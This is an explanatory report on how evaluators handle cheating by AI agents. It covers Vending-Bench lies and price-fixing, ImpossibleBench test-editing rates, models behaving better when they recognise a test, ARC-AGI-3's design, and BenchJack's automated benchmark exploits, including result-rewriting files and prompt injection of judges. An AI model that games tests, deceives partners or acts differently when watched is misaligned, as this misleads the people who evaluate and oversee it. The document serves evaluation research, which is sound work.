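An evaluator who finds an unforeseen strategy can change the environment so that the strategy no longer works. This is most justified when the strategy works only because the simulation differs from the real world, as may be true of refusing refunds. Andon Labs doesn't list a shop's reputation among the things that affect sales, so an agent may lose nothing by refusing every refund, whereas a real shop would lose customers. A patch could make unhappy customers buy less. Similarly, simulated suppliers could sometimes ask for proof of a competing quote. Both changes would still allow the strategies but give them realistic drawbacks, much as opponents do in a game.

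Patches can also remove behavior the evaluator wants to keep. Blocking email between agents in the arena would end the cartels, but also the honest trading. Agents may also find another strategy, as the seekers did after the hiders locked the ramps.

Designers can also patch an environment by adding rules. In December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business that made four sales and lost $177, and another that made none and lost $18. An agent that spent nothing would presumably have beaten all three models,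 so the rules limited misconduct but did not fix the null agent problem in the scoring.

The second option is to keep the strategy and count it as capability. This is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what an agent can achieve when free to try anything. Getting two competitors to raise their prices takes planning and persuasion, and a government worried about AI agents in real markets would want to know which models can do it. Keeping the strategy is also right when it is both legitimate and clever, like the loophole Opus 4.5 found in the airline's policy. A compromise is to limit the score an unusual strategy can receive, as ARC-AGI-3 does by capping credit for unusually efficient solutions.

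But readers can't tell from a single number how an agent earned it. GPT-6 Sol reached 93% of Astra's balance and cost $104 a run, compared with $810 for Astra. A shop owner who saw only those figures would probably choose Sol without knowing that it lies to suppliers.

That is the main argument for the third option, which is to leave the strategy in place and report conduct separately. Andon Labs does this in its written reports, although its leaderboard ranks models by money alone. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports both results for a set of cybersecurity tasks. On average, models passed 41.5% of the time, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The drawback of this option is the work of judging conduct. Kouremetis's study audited 1,518 attempts individually, and judging whether a vending agent lied requires comparing its emails with the information it had.

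The third option seems best for most of the conduct in Vending-Bench. The lies would sometimes work in real business, so removing them would make the simulation less realistic. But counting them as plain success would reward agents for behaviour their owners would not want.

### Tasks that can only be passed by cheating

Judging conduct is much easier if the evaluator builds the temptation to cheat into the task, as Efroni did with Terminal-Bench. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions specify a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime, so a correct function fails. An agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance with a line of code that gives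 the wrong answer for 7, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second one contradicts it by requiring a different answer to the same question. A language model wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers then checked that neither the original correct solution nor an empty one could pass, and discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting ones that failed this check. Agents could submit up to ten times. They could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them.

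GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are much smaller problems. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less in other tests.

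The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code for particular test cases, counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input, and redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods available. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

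The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. The loosest version told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a cheating agent was arguably obeying half of its instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions mentioned only the specification and the ban on editing tests. When the instructions told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, the same instruction reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

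Letting agents end the attempt by flagging the task for a person helped more there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. An evaluator whose harness gives agents no way to report a broken task may therefore be partly measuring the effect of not having that option.

For the same reason, these rates can't be used to correct a score on ordinary tasks. An agent may cheat only after honest attempts fail, and those always fail on an impossible task. Letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, which fits this explanation. The rates also exclude agents that try to cheat and fail.

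The impossible tasks can also test the language models that evaluators use to read transcripts, because every pass is a known cheat. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, so AISI has good reason to treat its monitor's counts as lower limits.

Later tests apply the idea outside programming puzzles. An OpenAI test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0% for Astra. Anthropic's Siren puts agents in realistic simulations designed to tempt them, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). *AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, plants opportunities for misconduct in four real codebases.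 It first gave the models a goal that conflicted with the task, and even an arbitrary goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to substantial misconduct. Its rates therefore help explain what makes misconduct more likely, but don't measure how often a model misbehaves in normal use.

### When the agent recognises the test

In all these tests, an agent may notice the trap and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

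A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted exploit and added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, so the drop may not be due only to knowing that it was in a test.

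Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across all of peralice's planted exploits, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with accidental flaws, it exploited them by doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the test timed. If that pattern holds more widely, tests with planted exploits will understate how often models exploit the accidental flaws that distort real benchmarks.

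*AutoHoney* found that recognising a test usually reduces models' misconduct but doesn't always prevent it. In Vending-Bench, recognising the simulation may have made Fable 5 behave worse. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it anyway. At another point, it reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated.

Recognising a test can also lower a score that doesn't measure conduct. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the original paper about how the simulation calculates demand. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed only small orders, and so missed wholesale prices. It finished 12th. Its caution may have had another cause, but its balance is hard to interpret as a measure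 of business skill alone.

An evaluator can't stop a capable model from recognising tests, but can measure how much that recognition changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes between whether a model knows it is being tested and whether it behaves the same when it isn't. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, that figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

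The simplest check is to test every planted exploit with and without a line identifying the test, as peralice did. If the cheating rate hardly changes, recognising the test probably matters little for that model. If the rate drops sharply when the line is included, the lower rate is a poor guide to behaviour in real use, and even the higher one may be too low, because the model may suspect a test without being told. In that case, accidental flaws in ordinary benchmarks are better evidence because nobody designed them to look tempting, but an evaluator has to find them before counting how often agents use them.

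## ARC-AGI-3: a benchmark built by a game studio

Evaluators can also look for accidental flaws before releasing a benchmark, as game studios do before releasing a game. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests for AI, set up a game studio to build ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal by making moves, and they score higher the fewer moves they need.

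### What the preview taught

The foundation first tested the format in July 2025, when it released three games to the public and kept three more hidden for a 30-day competition between AI agents. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), most people beat the games, but some were "too friendly to random search", so a program could beat them just by trying enough moves.

The winning agent, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried those actions more often. In one game, it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. The agent completed 18 levels and used 255,964 actions.

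The preview already scored agents by comparing their number of actions with people's. An agent called Explore It Till You Solve It completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only 5 levels, but it took 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. StochasticGoose still came first with 12.58%. Counting actions had penalized search without making it useless, so ARC Prize kept the count and also set out to design games that agents could rarely win by search.

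### The games and the people who made them

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. In one game, ls20, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches another object, then bring the symbol to that object.

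Twenty-five of the games are public, as a demonstration. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), allows games to rely on ideas that people have without special training: objects persist, some shapes lie inside others, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. Games may not use letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things, or conventions such as green for "go". Their public names are four-character codes because a descriptive name could give away the goal. Each game should have at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned instead of just getting bigger.

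The developers also had to avoid games that were near-copies of each other, which can distort a benchmark's average just as copied opponents distort a ranking. They checked whether one program could solve two games with at most half the combined code of two separate solutions. If each game needs a 200-line program but a single 150-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar.

A lead developer ran the studio's process and reviewed the work, other developers each built games, and an engineer wrote the testing tools. The studio began with Unity, a widely used game engine, but found it too slow and wrote its own, which had to run at 1,000 frames a second or more. Each game went through four stages:

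1. **Specification.** The developer described the idea, and the team reviewed it before anyone built the game.
2. **Internal.** The developer built a prototype and tried it on colleagues.
3. **External.** Members of the public played it.
4. **Done.** The game was ready for one of the three sets.

Developers got the most done when they had three or four games at different stages, although ARC Prize had expected each developer to finish one game before starting the next. Thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it.

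### Random play as a test

Before a game could move to the next stage, programs checked it for faults. In the first check, a program made up to 50,000 random moves and was not supposed to beat any level. This program is a more active version of the null agent. In the second, a program made a million random moves and was allowed to beat only the tutorial. The studio used a third run, also of a million moves, to find crashes, invalid images and other faults that appear only after unusual sequences of moves. Finally, a program replayed recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same moves still gave the same results, which would reveal any edit that had broken an old solution.

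A run of a million random moves with no wins is weaker evidence than it may seem. If one attempt at a level takes 100 moves, the run contains 10,000 attempts. If random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is still a 37% chance that the run will contain no wins.

The studio therefore also calculated the odds. A program starts at the beginning of a level and tries every available move. It records each position as a point on a graph and each move as an arrow between two points. If two routes lead to the same position, the program merges them. It continues until it has covered every position or reached a limit on time or size.

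The program can calculate exactly how often random moves would win if the graph is complete. Otherwise, it can set bounds on that probability, for instance by treating every unexplored position first as a loss and then as a win. ARC Prize allows random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. If a level offers four moves per turn and only one sequence wins, a six-move sequence would be too short, because random play would succeed once in 4,096 tries. A seven-move sequence would be long enough, because random play would succeed once in 16,384.

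Tutorial levels are an exception. In the first level of ls20, random play wins once in 355 tries, about 28 times as often as the rule allows. ARC Prize accepts this because an easy first level lets players learn how the game works without instructions.

The exception is hard to reconcile with the first check, which was supposed to show that random play could not beat any level. At 100 moves per try, a random player would get 500 tries at that tutorial in 50,000 moves and have a 76% chance of winning at least once. The studio presumably exempted tutorials from the first check too.

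These checks protect only against wins by random play. StochasticGoose preferred moves that changed something, and an agent like that may win a level far more often than a random one. A studio could add a stricter check by running the best agents from its preview on every new game.

The graph also depends on a short list of possible moves. An agent on a coding benchmark can type any command, so no program could list all its options. Evaluators of coding agents can still use the other checks, which are running trivial agents for a long time and replaying known solutions after every change.

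### Testing the games on newcomers

Random play can show that a level is hard to win by chance, but not that a person can understand it. To test that, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco, three days a week. Players received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got one attempt at each game, with no instructions and a 30-minute limit. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The benchmark includes 135 games, about a third of the number tested.

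Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Many games were completed by six or more people. A game that did not qualify went back to its developer.

To find out what had gone wrong, the team looked for levels where many people stopped, often because a rule was unclear or the difficulty jumped suddenly. They then watched replays of those levels move by move to see where players got stuck. Evaluators could easily do the same for ordinary agent tasks. Watching a few people attempt the Terminal-Bench task whose instructions omit where to save a script would probably have revealed the omission within minutes.

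Some testers responded to the payments much as a reward-hacking agent would, rushing through the session and abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions and thinks they misunderstood the incentives, although chasing the easiest $5 bonuses was a reasonable response to those incentives.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. This doesn't show that a typical person can solve them all. A game that only one person in ten could solve would still have a 26% chance of qualifying. *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because ARC Prize chose measures that guarantee a high human score and heavily penalise anything below it.

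OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, which supports part of this criticism. A model that scores 60% may therefore already be doing better than the average tester. The human tests do establish that no game is impossible, which is more than many agent benchmarks can show.

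### How moves become a score

ARC Prize scores each completed level with the formula

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one.

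The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. If an even number of people finished, it is the higher of the two middle counts. It excludes people who failed, which is one reason the average tester scores well below 100%.

Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. ARC Prize wanted scores to clearly separate agents that play almost as efficiently as people from agents that succeed by trial and error.

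To save money, the official tests also stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The agent in the example would therefore have to stop after 50 actions and would score nothing, though it would score 4% if it finished on the fiftieth. ARC Prize considers the effect of this limit negligible, and in absolute terms it is, but the first scores were also tiny. Without the limit, an agent that needed six times the baseline on every tutorial and got no further would have earned about 0.2%, which is what GPT-5.4 scored at launch.

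Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the number used in the paper's formula, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 3/15 | 11.3 |
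| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 4/15 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 5/15 | 0 |

The agent scores about 21% on this game, and its final score is its average across all the games. The exception for tutorials does little harm, because the weights limit an agent that wins only the first level by luck to 6.7% of the game's score.

The limit of 1.15 in the formula reduces the effect of exploits on the score. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds a trick that wins in two. Without the limit, the ratio would be 10 and its square 100, so this one level would outweigh all the others. With the limit, the agent gets only slightly more than full credit. This works even for exploits that nobody has found yet. A second limit keeps a game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes three levels out of five can get 40% at most.

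The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives two values for the first limit, the highest possible score for a level. The text sets it at 115%, but the formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. The difference can affect scores near the top. An agent that needs 10% more actions than the baseline on the first four levels and far fewer on the fifth would score 93% according to the text and 99% according to the formula.

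ARC Prize had already revised the scoring once. At launch, the baseline was the second-best person, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems with these rules. The baseline was so strict that, in the many games that hide information, one unlucky early guess could dominate a player's score. And because of the cap, a person who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still finish below 100%. ARC Prize also issued new versions of many of the games. Scores from before and after these changes aren't strictly comparable, though the changes are far too small to explain what happened next.

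### From less than 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their runs to find out why. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, while a provider adapter uses the company's own method of managing the model's memory.

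| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Around the end of July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures are among the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

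ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model played successfully and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It described each unfamiliar game to itself as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. This is close to what the designers hoped to test and very different from StochasticGoose's clicking.

Smaller systems improved too. The 2026 competition requires programs that run offline. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won it with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. According to ARC Prize, an earlier Tufa Labs entry used a freely available Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The team credited its gains to better models and using images rather than to hand-built tools.

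### ARC Prize's case for a plain harness

ARC Prize originally decided to test every model with the same short prompt, no tools and no special harness, because a harness can contain human intelligence. If an engineer has studied the games and written a strategy into the harness, a high score partly measures the engineer's intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

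ARC Prize also had evidence from a less extreme case, a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. On a version of another game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on a third game the score was 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids well enough, since the right strategy made such a difference, and that a strategy that works on some games may be useless on others. These results cover only two games, which is a small sample.

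Later harnesses did consistently better. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their 99% combines scores from two models. Opus 4.8 played every game, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80%, and the better score counted. The result covers only the public games, which any developer can study.

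ARC Prize created a separate leaderboard for such work and predicted that companies would build the most general ideas into their models, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning. Astra tends to write down rules for itself, which suggests that this may have happened, although the behavior could also have developed independently.

### OpenAI's objection

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI argued that the plain harness was flawed because, after each move, it deleted the private reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol had done beforehand. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again every turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

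OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI considers the higher score a better guide to what customers get, because it uses both settings in its own products and did not design them for puzzle games.

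François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Different companies would then use different settings, which Chollet called a "potential parity issue" but thought tolerable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

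ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which it says measure different things. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the provider adapter, the model provider's own system preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long histories.

The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. When the model solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

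Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, points out that the two figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize declined to call Astra's result artificial general intelligence.

### Which score to use

ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI the same test. By that standard, OpenAI has the better argument about memory, because a model that loses its reasoning every turn is taking a harder test than the human testers, who could remember their thoughts between moves.

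The standard harness is better for comparing companies because they all use the same one. With adapters, a difference between two models' scores could come from the models or from how each company manages memory. But the standard harness doesn't affect all models equally. It hurts a model trained to keep its reasoning more than one trained to leave itself good notes, so the scores partly measure note-taking.

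In the December results, Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20.5 points with the standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapters. Fable 5.2 beats Astra by 10.9 points with the standard harness, but it has no adapter score, so it is unknown which would score higher under the conditions their makers recommend.

The standard harness can also be treated as restricted play without stored reasoning, so Astra's drop from 99.9% to 62.7% measures how heavily it relies on that reasoning. Publishing both scores is therefore useful even to someone who thinks only one of them is fair. However, ARC Prize runs each test once instead of averaging repeated runs, so small differences, such as 98.4% versus 99.9%, may be due to chance.

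### Why careful testing did not make it last

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% just over five months after the benchmark's release. Nothing in the published results suggests that it did so by luck or through a broken level, so the studio's checks appear to have worked. But they weren't designed to predict how long the games would stay difficult. Human testers can show whether people will understand a game this year and next, but not what a model will be able to do after six more months of development.

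ARC Prize took precautions against training on similar puzzles, which can shorten a benchmark's useful life. Its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, required players to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids, which models received as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had never mentioned that code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the training data. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer new to them.

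The ARC Prize Foundation published fewer than a fifth of the ARC-AGI-3 games and deliberately made the private ones different. It also bars companies from keeping data from its tests, and tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can freely train models on the public games, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private games have leaked.

That warning sign works only if ARC Prize knows which set is harder to begin with, and its own documents conflict on this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly harder, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper, but that is only one model. If scores on both sets were close to 100%, the gap would disappear.

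ARC Prize's main defence is its plan to replace the benchmark roughly every year. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which will require agents to come up with new ideas, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, ARC-AGI-3 can still separate the leading models under the standard harness, where the best model has 19 points left to gain. The remaining difficulty comes partly from the games and partly from having to play them with only one's own notes.

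## BenchJack: an automated agent that attacks benchmarks

ARC Prize's runs of random moves show whether an agent can win by luck, but not what it could do if it deliberately looked for a way around the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tester that looks for such workarounds. Released in May 2026, BenchJack directs a coding agent to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without solving any of its tasks. The published experiments used Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent.

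This goal makes the findings easy to check, because anyone can run an exploit that BenchJack reports and look at the score. When a tester reports only that a scoring rule looks weak, someone still has to decide whether the weakness matters.

### How BenchJack builds an exploit

BenchJack begins with reconnaissance, reading the benchmark's code to find out how an evaluation works. It identifies the program that starts a run, the environment where the agent acts, the code that computes the score and the files that hold the expected answers. It also marks every point where the verifier reads something the agent wrote, since an agent could influence its own score there.

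It then scans the benchmark for eight known classes of flaw. Ordinary code-checking programs search for risky commands, but they can't determine whether a scoring rule makes sense, so the coding agent reads the rules too. BenchJack records each flaw's location, its severity and the tasks it affects.

Finally, BenchJack writes an exploit, a program that runs the benchmark and cheats. It looks at the tasks the exploit failed, revises the exploit and tries again until it can't raise the score.

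BenchJack must leave a benchmark's files unchanged until the run begins, because anyone could get a perfect score by rewriting the verifier beforehand. It must also start the benchmark through the official program and use either the benchmark's standard agent or a minimal one. The exploit may rely only on information a model could see and actions it could take during a normal run. A scripted stand-in replaces the language model and sends the commands a cheating model would send.

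BenchJack didn't always follow these rules. On WebArena, the stand-in also answered requests meant for the benchmark's language-model judge and marked the agent's answers correct, which a real agent could not do. This probably made little difference to the result, because the exploit had already found the right answers in the benchmark's own files.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues drew up the eight classes by studying earlier cases of reward hacking. In the table, a container is a sealed software environment that a benchmark sets up for a task.

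| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code includes the answers to 5,000 questions |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs text from the agent as a program | AgentBench's verifier could execute commands hidden in an answer |
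| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can give instructions to a language-model judge | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
| Weak string matching | The verifier accepts any answer that contains the right words | A long WebArena reply can pass with one right number among many wrong ones |
| Evaluation logic gap | The scoring skips a check or treats an error as acceptable | MLE-bench did not count a submission as failed if it crashed the scoring function |
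| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier accepts results that the agent could have changed | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | AgentBench lets the container for its database tasks control other containers on the machine |

Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws worse. On AgentBench, an agent could have combined them with the remote code execution flaw to take over the machine running the test, though BenchJack only changed the scores.

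The same paper turns the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions focus on cheating, whereas the Agentic Benchmark Checklist also covers whether a task tests the right ability. Some items are simple precautions, such as running the verifier outside the agent's container and trying a null agent on every task. For one item, reviewers go through every input the scoring code reads and consider "what if the agent controlled this?"

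### Why SWE-bench's verifier accepts false results

SWE-bench's verifier installs the agent's code in a container, runs the tests there and reads the results from a log. It restores the official test files before running the tests, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But it leaves other files the agent added, and the test runner loads certain kinds of file automatically. An agent can use such a file to change the reported result of every test. With a nine-line file, BenchJack passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing a bug.

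Better tests would not have prevented this. Even when a test detects that the bug is still there, the agent's file changes the failure to a pass before the verifier reads the log. Developers of online games avoid a similar problem by keeping score on their own servers, because players can alter the programs on their own computers.

Coding benchmarks can't keep the agent's work entirely separate from the test, because the test has to run the agent's code. A safer design would run the code in one container and send its outputs to a second container, where a verifier compares them with the expected outputs. The code then couldn't mark its own wrong answers as correct.

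### What BenchJack found

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks. The table shows the hack rate, the share of tasks that an exploit passes without solving, before and after one round of repairs.

| Benchmark | Main flaw | Hack rate at first | Hack rate in a new attack after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (long programming projects) | Isolation, trusted output | 100% | 100% |
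| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | Available answers, logic gap | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Isolation | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench (tasks with written guidance) | Isolation | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | Trusted output | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena (network management) | Remote code execution | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming tasks) | Isolation, trusted output | 100% | 23% |
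| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | Remote code execution | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld (desktop computing) | Trusted output | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena (websites) | Available answers, weak matching | 100% | 6% |

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the others. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across all ten.

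The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to cheat, because most flaws affect either a single task or every task. Suppose a benchmark of 500 tasks has 40 flaws that each affect a different task, and one flaw in the scoring program that affects all 500. Repairing the 40 single-task flaws would leave the hack rate at 100%, while repairing only the scoring program would cut it to 8%.

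Isolation failures were less common than remote code execution and logic gaps, but they usually exposed the whole benchmark. An attacker usually had to exploit the other two case by case. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was an isolation failure, trusted output or both. An agent can exploit these flaws without understanding the task, since the same trick works whether the task is about dates or encryption.

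An evaluator with limited time should therefore inspect the shared software before reading individual tasks. OpenAI's engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, but a flaw outside the tasks still let BenchJack pass all 500.

### Repairing a bug and undoing a design

A second coding agent then repaired the benchmarks, using the exploits and the list of flaws. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, its hack rate fell by more than half on only four: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Retesting only the original exploits would therefore have made the benchmarks look safer than they were.

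On several of the others, BenchJack found another way to exploit the same weakness. The repaired SWE-bench Verified rejected submissions containing the kinds of file used in the first exploit, so BenchJack put its code in an ordinary project file. The repaired Terminal-Bench protected the test results as they were sent to the verifier, but the agent still had full control of the container that produced them. MLE-bench's repair removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the agent could reconstruct them from public competition data.

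Wang and colleagues distinguish a bug, which a patch can fix, from a design choice that the benchmark's makers have to undo. AgentBench's main flaw was a bug in its verifier, which ran part of the agent's answer as a program. The repaired version treats that answer only as data. After the repair, the new exploit passed none of the database tasks but passed 135 operating-system tasks.

The problem with FrontierSWE's design is that the verifier runs in the same environment where the agent has just worked. An agent with full control of that environment can alter anything the verifier will use, including new protections. Giving the verifier its own container would fix this. Across the ten benchmarks, repairs held best when the verifier read data from a place the agent did not control.

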